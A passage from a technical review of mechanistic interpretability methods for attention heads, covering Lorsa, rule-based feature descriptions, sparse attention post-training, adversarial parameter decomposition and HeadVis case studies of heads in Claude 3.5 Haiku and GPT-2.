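Lorsa is the most exposed to this problem. He et al. report that its query and key weights don't merely copy the original ones, which they see as distinguishing it from methods that only decompose the OV circuits. But this also means we can't assume that Lorsa and the original layer attend to a token for the same reasons. Methods that rebuild the attention pattern avoid this error but can still use the wrong features. For example, if names and repeated words nearly always coincide in the training text, a feature for either would give the right pattern.

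*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) sets a stricter standard for replacement models: changing the replacement should have the same effect as changing the original. For attention, one could take a feature pair that matters in the stand-in, remove the query-side feature from the original head's input, and check whether the head's attention weights change as the stand-in predicts. The tests described above only compare outputs or remove parts of the stand-in, so they do not check this.

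*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a tool for Qwen3-1.7B that replaces the MLP layers with transcoders and the attention layers with Lorsa. For each Lorsa head in a graph, the tool lists the query and key features that contribute most to the head's attention. Earlier graphs lacked this information because they froze the attention patterns. However, the list explains the attention of the Lorsa head rather than that of the original model, and this distinction matters more now that researchers use Lorsa to trace whole computations.

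Exact agreement on a prompt wouldn't show that the replacement computes its output the same way as the original. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that in the earlier attribution graphs, the replacement always matches the original because error nodes make up for whatever the transcoders miss. Lorsa's errors affect similar tokens and have similar directions to those of SAEs trained on the same layers, so both methods may be missing the same parts of the computation.

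### Restating attention features as rules

Another approach keeps the original head and replaces only its description. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of every head in GPT-2 small, and used existing SAEs for the residual stream that the heads read. They then tried to use pairs of input features to predict when each output feature is active.

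Two numbers from the weights describe the role of a key-side feature $f_k$. Its match with a query-side feature, $f_q^T W_{QK} f_k$, determines how much attention it attracts. Its value score, $u^T W_V f_k$, determines whether it raises or lowers the output feature with direction $u$. These give three kinds of rules:

- A skip-gram rule says that the output feature is active if one feature appeared earlier and another is present now. In one first-layer head, "If" followed later by "then" accounts for most of a feature's activity.
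- An absence rule says that a third feature prevents this. It attracts more attention than the first feature but has a negative value score.
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurred. One feature is more active when "games" has appeared several times.

Absence rules, in which a token's presence turns a feature off, follow from the softmax. One feature in GPT-2 is active at the "com" in a web address because the head attends to the "://" before it, but "twitter" in the address suppresses it. Suppose "://" has an attention score of 3 and a value score of 2, while "twitter" has an attention score of 5 and a value score of −1. The output is 2 with "://" alone, but when both are present, "twitter" gets 88% of the attention and the output falls to about −0.6, so the feature is off. People who look only at texts that activate the feature are likely to miss this rule, because those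 texts don't show what turns it off.

To find skip-gram rules, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 key-side features with the highest value scores and the 100 best-matching query-side features for each. They ranked these 10,000 pairs either by their weights or by how much each affected the output feature on a small set of texts. About 100 rules described most features well, though accuracy was lower in later layers. The test was fairly easy because the rules only had to separate a feature's 100 strongest activations from texts where it was completely inactive.

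Skip-gram rules are therefore enough to describe many features roughly, especially in early layers, but a full description also needs absence rules. More than a quarter of the features in the first layer have at least one absence rule. Friedman and colleagues tested these rules by adding the distracting word to the start of texts that matched a skip-gram rule. The feature's activation fell further with each copy they added. This is causal evidence from the original model, but any extra word takes up some attention, so part of the drop may not be specific to the distractor. Friedman and colleagues found only a few counting rules.

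The method assumes that the feature which attracts attention also supplies the content, which Friedman and colleagues acknowledge isn't necessarily true. For instance, a head that checks whether the previous word was an adjective attends by position but copies information about meaning. Similarly, induction heads match the preceding token but copy the current one. The rules also treat each pair separately, while a real attention score adds up contributions from many pairs, some of them negative.

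### Retraining the model to attend less

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model itself. They continue training an existing model so that its heads use as few links between tokens as possible. Each link gets a gate that is either open or closed, and the probability that it is open is

$$p_{q,k} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x_q^T W_{QK} x_k}}.$$

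The head multiplies its usual attention weights by these gates. It doesn't rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, so it can read nothing and doesn't need an attention sink.

Training minimises the expected number of open gates, subject to the model's prediction loss staying below a chosen limit. A multiplier automatically increases the pressure to close gates while the loss is under the limit and reduces it when the loss goes over. Draye and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, leaving 0.22% of the links in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo-7B. The average GPT-2 head then uses far fewer than one link per token.

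| | Original GPT-2 | Sparse GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | 3.48 | about 3.50 |
| Heads that explain 90% of copying a letter sequence | 61 | 9 |
| Heads that carry 80% of the influence of "large" on "small" | more than 40 | 5 |

The last row is about the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". With only five heads to examine, Draye and colleagues could calculate how every feature in the attribution graph affected those heads' queries and keys. Features for bracketed tokens had the most influence on the queries, and features for "opposite" and "large" had the most influence on the keys. Across ten such graphs, explaining 90% of an edge took about one-sixteenth as many query-key pairs as in the original model. Computing one graph's attributions took minutes instead of hours.

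Draye and colleagues say that this agrees with what Kamath and colleagues found in Haiku. The same concepts do appear in both models, but the "opposite" features were on the query side of Haiku's heads, where suppressing them changed the answer, and are on the key side in the sparse GPT-2. The two models may work differently, and the GPT-2 result comes from attribution alone, without editing the features. Still, the comparison shows that two analyses can find the same features but differ on how a head uses them.

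A larger concern is that the retrained model may not compute its answers as the original did. For example, Draye and colleagues trained two small transformers to add two-digit numbers, one of them with a penalty on attention links. Both got the sums right. The sparse model attended to the digits it had to add, and then to the carried digit only when there was one. The ordinary model spread its attention over nearly everything, and nobody could have worked out its method from the sparse one.

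Draye and colleagues start from the original weights and add a loss that keeps the new model's predictions close to the old ones. The sparse OLMo also largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks. This is only partial evidence that the new model can stand in for the original, because the loss and the benchmarks compare behavior, and the retraining is meant to reorganize how the model produces that behavior. Draye and colleagues also warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

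The objection no longer applies if people use the sparse model in place of the original, because the explanation is then about the model they are using. The sparse version of OLMo had a loss of about 2.29, compared with 2.25 for the original, which corresponds to about 4% more uncertainty about each token.

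## Splitting the weights into parts that can be removed

Stand-ins and retrained models may not compute their answers as the original does. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by splitting up the original weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any given text. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) scaled this approach up to a small but complete language model. They call their method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

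### What the training demands

Each part is a rank-one matrix, which reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. Singular value decomposition also splits a matrix into rank-one parts, but VPD's parts needn't be perpendicular and can outnumber the matrix's rows, so they can represent more features than there are dimensions.

A separate network looks at the model's activations and gives every part a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at every token. The model then runs with each part multiplied by

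$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1.$$

A part with an importance of 1 stays in place whatever $r$ is, while $r$ can remove all or some of a part with an importance of 0. Training adjusts the parts and the importance network together, to keep the model's output the same while marking as few parts important as possible. An extra penalty on parts that are important at many tokens discourages a single part from doing two unrelated jobs. The difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts goes into a remainder, which must also be removable.

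*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) described an earlier version that chose $r$ at random. VPD also uses gradient ascent to search for the values of $r$ that damage the output most. Suppose the importance network marks 100 parts as removable, of which 50 each add 0.1 to an attention score and 50 each subtract 0.1. Removing all 100 leaves the score unchanged. Removing each part with a probability of one half typically changes the score by about 0.5. Removing only the 50 that subtract raises it by 5. Random removal will almost never select that combination, but gradient ascent can find it.

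After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched twice for the smallest set of parts that preserves this prediction. The first search tested each set only by removing all the other parts. The second used random and adversarial removal of the other parts.

| | Set found without removal tests | Set found with them |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in the set | 6 | 150 |
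| Probability of "her", only the set kept | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Other parts removed at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Other parts removed adversarially | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The set of six looks like a complete explanation and even outperforms the full model, but it leaves out the parts that suppress other predictions. A search using only random removal found 14 parts, which failed the adversarial test just as badly. The forum announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concludes that this casts some doubt on most published subnetworks, since the methods that found them rarely include an adversary.

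An SAE feature describes a vector that the model has computed, so one still has to work out which weights respond to it. A VPD part is a piece of the weights themselves, so removing it changes the original model, and no substitute layer is needed. But keeping only the parts with an importance above zero on a text raises the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12% of its training compute.

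### Pairs of query and key parts

The model has 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six heads. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 28 million parameters outside the embeddings. About 10,000 parts remained in use, and an average of 205 matter at each token. The team studied attention mainly in the second layer (layer 1), which has 15 query parts and 48 key parts in use.

Let query part $i$ read the direction $r_i$ of the residual stream and write $w_i^h$ into the query of head $h$. Let key part $j$ read $\tilde r_j$ and write $\tilde w_j^h$ into the key. A part reads the same direction for all six heads but can write something different into each. The model uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), so the match also depends on the rotation $R_\Delta$ for the distance between the two tokens. Apart from the remainder, the attention score is

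$$s_h(q,k) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_i \sum_j (r_i^T x_q)\,\big((w_i^h)^T R_\Delta\, \tilde w_j^h\big)\,(\tilde r_j^T x_k).$$

This has the same form as the sum over pairs of features, with parts of the weights in place of SAE features. Each term is the pair's data-dependent interaction strength, meaning what the two parts contribute to the score on this particular text. (Bushnaq and colleagues leave out the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$.)

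The static interaction strength measures what a pair would contribute if both parts were active:

$$\pm\,\lVert r_i\rVert\,\lVert \tilde r_j\rVert\,(w_i^h)^T R_\Delta\,\tilde w_j^h.$$

The strength of a pair comes from the weights, except for its sign. Reversing both the direction a part reads and the direction it writes leaves the part unchanged, so the researchers take the sign from the part's average activation on tokens where it matters. They then standardise the strengths within each head, because each head has its own softmax. A high value therefore means that a pair is strong relative to other pairs in the same head, but doesn't show how much it adds to an attention score.

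The whole layer has 15 query parts and 48 key parts, so there are only 720 pairs to examine. The masks that researchers trained for GPT-2's attention patterns kept at least 25,000 feature pairs per layer, although GPT-2 is a different model and those pairs were counted separately for each head.

### Attending to the previous token

Head 1.1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and other heads in the layer also attend to that token. The layer's largest query part (316) matters at 96.7% of tokens, and its largest key part (329) matters at 99.8%. In head 1.1 and several others, the static interaction between these two parts is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones.

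When two parts are nearly always active, RoPE makes their contribution to the attention score depend on distance. Without RoPE, they would add about the same amount to every score, and that amount would cancel in the softmax. If they add 2 more to the previous token's score than to the score of a token ten places back, they multiply the previous token's weight relative to the other token's by about 7, whatever the two tokens are.

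Bushnaq and colleagues removed the layer's query parts one at a time and measured average attention. Removing part 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other part made no visible difference. This is good causal evidence because the edit directly changes the layer's queries and the researchers measured attention itself. The experiment tests the query part rather than the pair, but subtracting only the pair's term from the scores also eliminates the attention to recent tokens.

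The heads that share this behaviour seem to copy different information. The directions their OV circuits read overlap about as much as those of random matrices, or slightly less. With several heads, the layer may be able to copy more of the previous token's residual vector than it could with one.

A part that spans several heads shows that the heads use the same information to determine where they attend, but not that they depend on one another. VPD splits the query weights of all six heads together, and its objective penalizes using more parts. If two heads read the same direction at the same tokens, one part covering both is penalized less than two separate ones. Bushnaq and colleagues also avoid calling this sharing attention superposition, a term they reserve for layers that perform more computations than they have heads.

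### Finding the last syntactic boundary

Query part 316 also pairs with key part 119, which is active on punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the" and "and". Key part 119 matters at 16% of tokens. The query is the same almost everywhere, so whether this match occurs depends on the key.

This pair interacts most strongly at longer distances, and the range differs between heads. Head 1.4 attends to boundaries many tokens back, while heads 1.0 and 1.5 attend to boundaries a few tokens back. Head 1.2 responds slightly, and only to very recent boundaries. In head 1.1, the pair mainly makes boundary tokens attend to themselves. On example texts, the pair's data-dependent strengths account for much of the attention that most heads give to full stops, commas and line breaks. Bushnaq and colleagues do not report removing key part 119, so the evidence for this behaviour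 comes from attribution.

They suggest that the model needs to know the last boundary for tasks such as closing brackets, and one of their examples is consistent with this. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. In layer 1, "v" attends to "<" through query part 316, paired with both key part 329 and key part 119. The information this brings to "v" then helps activate a query part in layer 2 that matches key parts for opening brackets, an example of Q-composition. Removing the relevant output parts of layer 1's attention at "v" reduced the probability of ">" to 0.015.

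### "It is" and "there is"

Query part 308 is active on forms of "to be" and on similar verbs such as "seems" and "remains". It has strong static interactions with key part 218, which is active on "it", and key part 485, which is most active on "there" and less so on "here" and "it". Both interactions are concentrated in head 1.3, with a smaller share in head 1.5, so this behaviour is much less spread out across heads than attention to the previous token.

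The two pairs partly overlap. Part 218 contributes more to attention from "is" to "it", while part 485 also covers "there is" and "here are". The same four value parts most often matter alongside both, and one more matters only alongside 485. The detector is crude, since a verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

Query part 308 is about as active in "she is" as in "it is", but it usually has no causal importance in "she is", because its effect on the score also depends on how active the matching key part is at the earlier word. Suppose the query part's activation at "is" is 4, the scaled match factor is 0.2, and key part 218 has an activation of 4 at "it" but only 0.1 at "she". Multiplied together, these add 3.2 points to the score of "it", which multiplies its relative attention weight by about 25. They add only 0.08 points to the score of "she", which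 raises its weight by 8%. The query part's activations alone would suggest that it responds to verbs, but its causal importance shows that it affects the output mostly when a suitable word came earlier.

Importance therefore has to depend on context. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) illustrates this with "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". A rule based on one token at a time would give both mentions of "bank" the same importance, though the second probably matters more for what follows. VPD's importance network uses the text before and after each token, so it can mark the key part at "there" as important when "is" comes next, even though the model computes that key without using "is".

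But causal importance concerns a part's effect on the model's output, so a query part could shift a head's attention a great deal and still have an importance of 0 if nothing later depends on what the head copies. The importance values are also predictions by a trained network. The evidence for the "it is" detector consists of these predictions, the interaction strengths and example texts. Bushnaq and colleagues don't report removing part 308 on texts with "it is" and measuring how attention changes.

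### How far to trust the parts

The parts labelled removable can't be removed in every combination. In a search by gradient ascent, the divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 with 20 steps and 40.2 with 320, by which point the output no longer resembled the original. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because the search could add up many small, unrelated effects, as in the example with 100 parts. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

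The parts also vary between training runs. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and matched each part with its closest counterpart, the average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions that parts read and only 0.28 for whole parts. For untrained parts, the figures were 0.13 and 0.01. Transcoder features trained to reproduce each layer's output scored 0.81. So query part 308 may have no exact equivalent in another run, even if the behaviour it belongs to appears there. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many different decompositions could be equally faithful.

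The compute required is another obstacle. Judging by its dimensions, the importance network has about 540 million parameters, nearly 20 times as many as the weights it helps to decompose. Training ran for 400,000 steps and about 13 billion tokens, with several rounds of gradient ascent at each step. The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* nevertheless describes the approach as more or less ready for models that people care about.

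An outside comparison gives reason for doubt. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD to one matrix in each of three larger models and compared it with their own method. In one test, they gave a language model four texts on which a part was active and one on which a different part was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. In another, they removed the parts that most influenced a chosen feature and measured how well the change was confined to that feature, compared with removing random parts.

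| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd text found, VPD (chance: 20%) | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Odd text found, Cao and colleagues' method | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Precision of edits, VPD (random parts: 1) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Precision of edits, Cao and colleagues' method | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

These results may understate what VPD can do. Cao and colleagues trained on 2 billion tokens and gave VPD's loss terms the same weights in all three models, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues advise tuning those weights for each model. None of the three matrices was a query or key matrix, so the test provides little evidence about attention scores.

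Cao and colleagues' method ties each part to a feature of the residual stream and trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's own output instead of the model's final prediction. In GPT-2 small, they removed one query part and one key part from the weights of head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, and its attention to the repeated name dropped substantially. Removing a query part and a key part from induction head 5.5 likewise suppressed its induction pattern. That query part is active on names and that key part on tokens that follow names, although the head needs to find the token that followed one particular name.

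## What heads do across ordinary text

Researchers called GPT-2's head 5.5 an "induction head" because of how it behaved on repeated tokens, and they named the S-inhibition heads for their behavior on sentences in which one person gives something to another. Such prompts make up a tiny share of the text a model processes, so a head may do other things on the rest. Researchers can check an explanation based on a single task by running the head on a large sample of ordinary text and looking at where it attends.

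In May 2026, Luger and colleagues at Anthropic released HeadVis, an interactive tool that makes this check much easier. They used it to study four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### From attention patterns to features

The tool plots all of a model's heads by metrics such as the induction score, which measures how much a head attends like an induction head. Heads with extreme values often do something interpretable. For each head, the user can then read the texts where it attends most strongly and samples where its attention is weaker.

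Token pairs that look different to a reader may still have similar queries and keys. HeadVis therefore also plots the top principal components of a head's queries, keys and outputs, using the token pairs that contribute most to the head's output. Separate clusters suggest that the head has more than one behavior, but Luger and colleagues treat the clusters only as a source of hypotheses, because keys can vary a lot along a direction that has no effect on the attention score.

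For any pair of tokens, the tool can also list the feature pairs that contribute most to the attention score, and the features that the head reads and writes through its OV circuit. In Haiku, these features come from a crosscoder with 10 million features. Luger and colleagues' public code needs a trained feature dictionary for this step, but only the model for the metrics and plots. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

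### Induction on sounds

One of the four heads performs induction in poetry. In one poem, the word "gleam" ends a line and has not appeared before, so an ordinary induction head would have no earlier occurrence to match. This head still attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The largest term in its score pairs a query-side feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a key-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then raises the probability of another line break, just as it would raise the probability of the attended token in any induction head.

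The rhyme head is unusual only in what it matches, and the matching happens entirely in the QK circuit. Haiku's early induction heads mostly match exact tokens, while those in the middle layers also match words with their translations or antonyms, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another. The evidence for the rhyme head consists of attention patterns and attributions, and doesn't include edits to the sound features.

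### Three behaviors in one head, many features in another

Gurnee and colleagues studied an early head that helps Haiku measure line width by attending from each line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the same head also connects the two pieces of years such as 1776 and the pieces of long words, for instance by attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three behaviors account for most of the examples Luger and colleagues looked at, and form separate clusters in the queries, keys and outputs.

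The head attends strongly within a year only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that attributions on single examples did not reveal. So knowing that a behavior exists, and even which features take part, is not enough to predict when it will occur.

The answer-selection head, which Kamath and colleagues had studied on multiple-choice questions, is harder to describe. None of the texts where it attends most strongly contains such a question, and its queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud. In a sentiment-classification example and a two-speaker dialogue, the attributions have the same general form as before. Key-side features mark some content as relevant, query-side features indicate that the model is about to produce matching content, and the OV circuit copies the relevant content. But the features differ completely from one example to the next.

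These might be many behaviors that happen to look alike. To find out, Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and looked for other features that gave similar results. The closest ones also mark relevant content. They are nearly perpendicular to "correct answer" in the residual stream, so the head's key weights map features that are otherwise distinct to similar results. For the line-width head, the features closest to a year feature are all about years.

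Luger and colleagues think the answer-selection head probably has a single general purpose. However, they examined only a few examples, and "relevant content" is too vague a description to test against thousands of texts. One possible experiment is to add a sentiment feature to a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. If the keys are similar enough, this should draw the head's attention to that option, even though the two kinds of feature don't normally occur together.

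### The item that does not belong

The remaining head, in a middle layer, attends mostly between places, people and teams. It attends from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. In sentences that Luger and colleagues wrote themselves, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. It also attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only non-European country in the list.

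A further test used 185 generated sentences, each of which names five cities and says they are all in one country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any other. If the head ignored which country each city is in, we would expect this in about 20% of cases.

The head's queries and keys show how this works. Luger and colleagues computed a query for each country and a key for each city from separate short phrases, then subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key.

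| Vectors they compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| Country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| Country's query and other cities' keys | +0.01 |

In the residual stream, a country is somewhat similar to its own cities. The head's query and key weights reverse this relationship, which lowers the scores of the country's own cities and leaves those of foreign cities unchanged. A foreign city listed among domestic ones therefore gets the most attention. For example, if four domestic cities score −2 and the foreign city scores 0, the foreign city receives about 65% of the attention that goes to the five. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression. It resembles Haiku's discordance heads, whose attention to "banana" rises when the stated color is wrong.

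The pattern is much less clear on ordinary text. Some of the head's strongest examples don't involve places, and in others every place belongs to the same region. Same-set suppression is probably part of what the head does with places, but not all of it.

### Attention to a word that seems to mean nothing

In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", which looked like noise. The largest term in the attention score was positive, and it paired an Ivory Coast feature at the query with a Zambian feature at "a".

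Luger and colleagues looked for the source of that feature. The only earlier word connected to Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. They ranked all of Haiku's heads by how strongly they attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and found an earlier head whose OV circuit writes these Zambian features. The later head then reads them in its keys, which is an example of K-composition.

They tested this explanation by replacing "Ivory Coast" with other names.

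| Name in place of "Ivory Coast" | Attention weight on "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries | 0.27 (median) |

The low values for Zambia and Lusaka fit same-set suppression. But the median for other countries is also far below 0.87, so something besides the mismatch must draw attention from "Ivory" to "a". The positive term is unexpected, since foreign cities were neutral in the earlier comparison. A general attraction between places would be the same for all of them, so subtracting the averages may have hidden it.

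Changing a name changes every feature at that token, so it provides weaker evidence than editing the Zambian feature alone. A more direct test would remove the earlier head's contribution from the later head's key at "a" and measure the attention again. The example still shows a problem with surveys that classify heads by the words they attend to, because an earlier head can move the feature that drives attention to an unrelated word.

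### How labels from single tasks hold up

In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 lowers the probability of the correct name on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that the same behavior is useful on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its probability, which helps the model predict "war". On the IOI task, the head suppresses the correct name because the name mover heads have already predicted it.

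This head matches what the model is about to predict with what the text already contains. McDougall and colleagues tested this in the weights, using the direction that predicts each token as a query and every token's vector after the first MLP layer as a key. For about 96% of the vocabulary, the highest-scoring key was the token's own. The match was much weaker when the query represented a token that was present rather than predicted, so the head doesn't simply match repeated words.

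They then kept only what head 10.7 copies from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts at the current position, and replaced the rest with averages. This preserved 95% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions across a large sample of web text. When they also restricted the head's output to suppressing the token it attended to, 77% of the effect remained. Few explanations of a head have passed such a broad test. However, the test did not change the attention weights. Restricting the queries to the directions for predicted tokens preserved less of the effect, so the head probably uses other features too.

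A label can also be right but incomplete. GPT-2 has two induction heads in layer 5, and features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) led Kissane and colleagues to suspect that head 5.1 needs a longer match than head 5.5. They tested this on passages from ordinary text in which at least two tokens in a row had occurred before. When they replaced the earlier of the two tokens, so that only one still matched, head 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's average was still 0.43.

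The same approach clarified the "position" signal that Wang and colleagues found on the IOI task. On ordinary text, the SAE features that carry this signal are active on repeated words whose first mention came just before or after "and". Kissane and colleagues therefore replaced the outputs of the relevant attention layers with those from altered prompts. Prompts with new names and added filler text preserved 93% of the effect on the answer, as long as the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. The signal therefore depends at least partly on the word "and", consistent with the features Ge and colleagues found.

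### Surveys of every head

Kissane and colleagues also examined the ten output features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. All ten were related in only 14 heads, and they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. They confirmed one case without SAEs: removing head 10.2 hurt performance more than removing any other head in its layer, both when the model had to repeat a digit and when it had to complete a web address. But the 90% estimate may be too high, because a head that finds relevant content by one rule and copies whatever is there would also write many unrelated features.

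*Successor Heads* (2023) reports a similar result for a head in Pythia-1.4B known for continuing sequences such as days and numbers. On random passages of ordinary text, the head showed four behaviors.

A more recent survey, *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, labels the features that heads match by automatically searching for the meaning of the top three singular vectors of every head in Llama 3.2-1B. In one head of layer 11, a pair of singular vectors matches festival words at the query with months and holidays at the key, so the head attends from "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween". Setting that pair's singular value to zero weakened this attention. Another pair in the same head concerns places.

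The labels for the "Halloween" pair predict very well which texts activate it, but the paper warns that automatic labeling can produce plausible descriptions even for random directions. Many other singular vectors scored zero. The choice of the top three is also questionable, because Franco and colleagues found that the largest terms in a head's score often belong to its smallest singular values. The survey therefore provides many hypotheses about features but includes ablations for only some examples.

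Other surveys use the text alone. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, ran Mistral-7B on passages from novels and sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads into twelve categories, such as the previous token or an earlier occurrence of the same token. With attention sinks excluded, the median head gave only 23% of its attention to its largest category, and Oskin classed 1,005 heads as diffuse. A diffuse head isn't necessarily polysemantic. The answer-selection head, for example, would probably look diffuse because relevant content can be almost anywhere in the text. When Oskin merged the categories into four families, 191 heads gave nearly all their attention to nearby tokens.

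*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) uses a language model to write short programs that predict a head's attention pattern from the text, without access to the features of the model being studied. Replacing the best-predicted quarter of heads with programs raised perplexity by as little as 16%. If a program predicts a head's attention perfectly, explaining the head through internal features adds little about when and where it attends.

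Many of the successful programs, however, just attend to the first token. Suppose a head gives that token a weight of 0.8 and another token 0.2. A program that always puts all its weight on the first token overlaps with the true pattern by 0.8/1.2, or 67%, on the measure Hayes and colleagues use, but it misses the weight on the other token, which is the only informative part. In GPT-2 and TinyLlama, deleting the best-predicted heads affected benchmark scores about as little as replacing them with programs, at least until a third to a half of the heads were gone. A substantial fraction of heads also stayed below 60% overlap, and features may be most needed to explain those heads.

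*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) grouped attention patterns from every head of three code models by visual shape. Some heads produced many different shapes, but the method does not identify what causes them.

### Several behaviors, shared behaviors and many dimensions

A neuron in an MLP layer can write only one direction. If it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to tell which one occurred. An attention head can write many directions, so the line-width head could write one direction for the width of a line and another for the pieces of a word. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can therefore be polysemantic without sharing any of its behaviors with other heads. They haven't determined whether this is true of the line-width head.

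They suspect that attention superposition exists too, but say they have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". Haiku's boundary heads don't qualify, because each makes sense by itself. He et al. read their results as evidence of superposition. Bushnaq et al. avoid the term, although their weight parts usually span several heads. The disagreement is therefore partly about what should count as superposition.

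Even a head with one purpose may be hard to describe, because its score can depend on as many singular pairs as the head has dimensions. Luger and colleagues think that most attention behaviors might need only two to six dimensions, but that some might need nearly all of them. Their main candidate for a behavior that can't be reduced to a few dimensions is that of the answer-selection head. This head's keys for different kinds of relevant content are similar, which might be evidence against that view, but the small differences between them may matter. If the keys were identical, the head could not pick the right item in a text that contains several kinds.

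This is a problem for output SAEs, multi-token transcoders and Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which split attention into simple units that each write a single direction. These methods can separate the three behaviors of a polysemantic head, but they also break up a general behavior such as copying into many units. One Lorsa head, for example, performs induction only for "you". Luger and colleagues propose starting with the line-width head by finding three sets of attention weights that each perform one of its behaviors, then checking that together they reproduce the original head's output.
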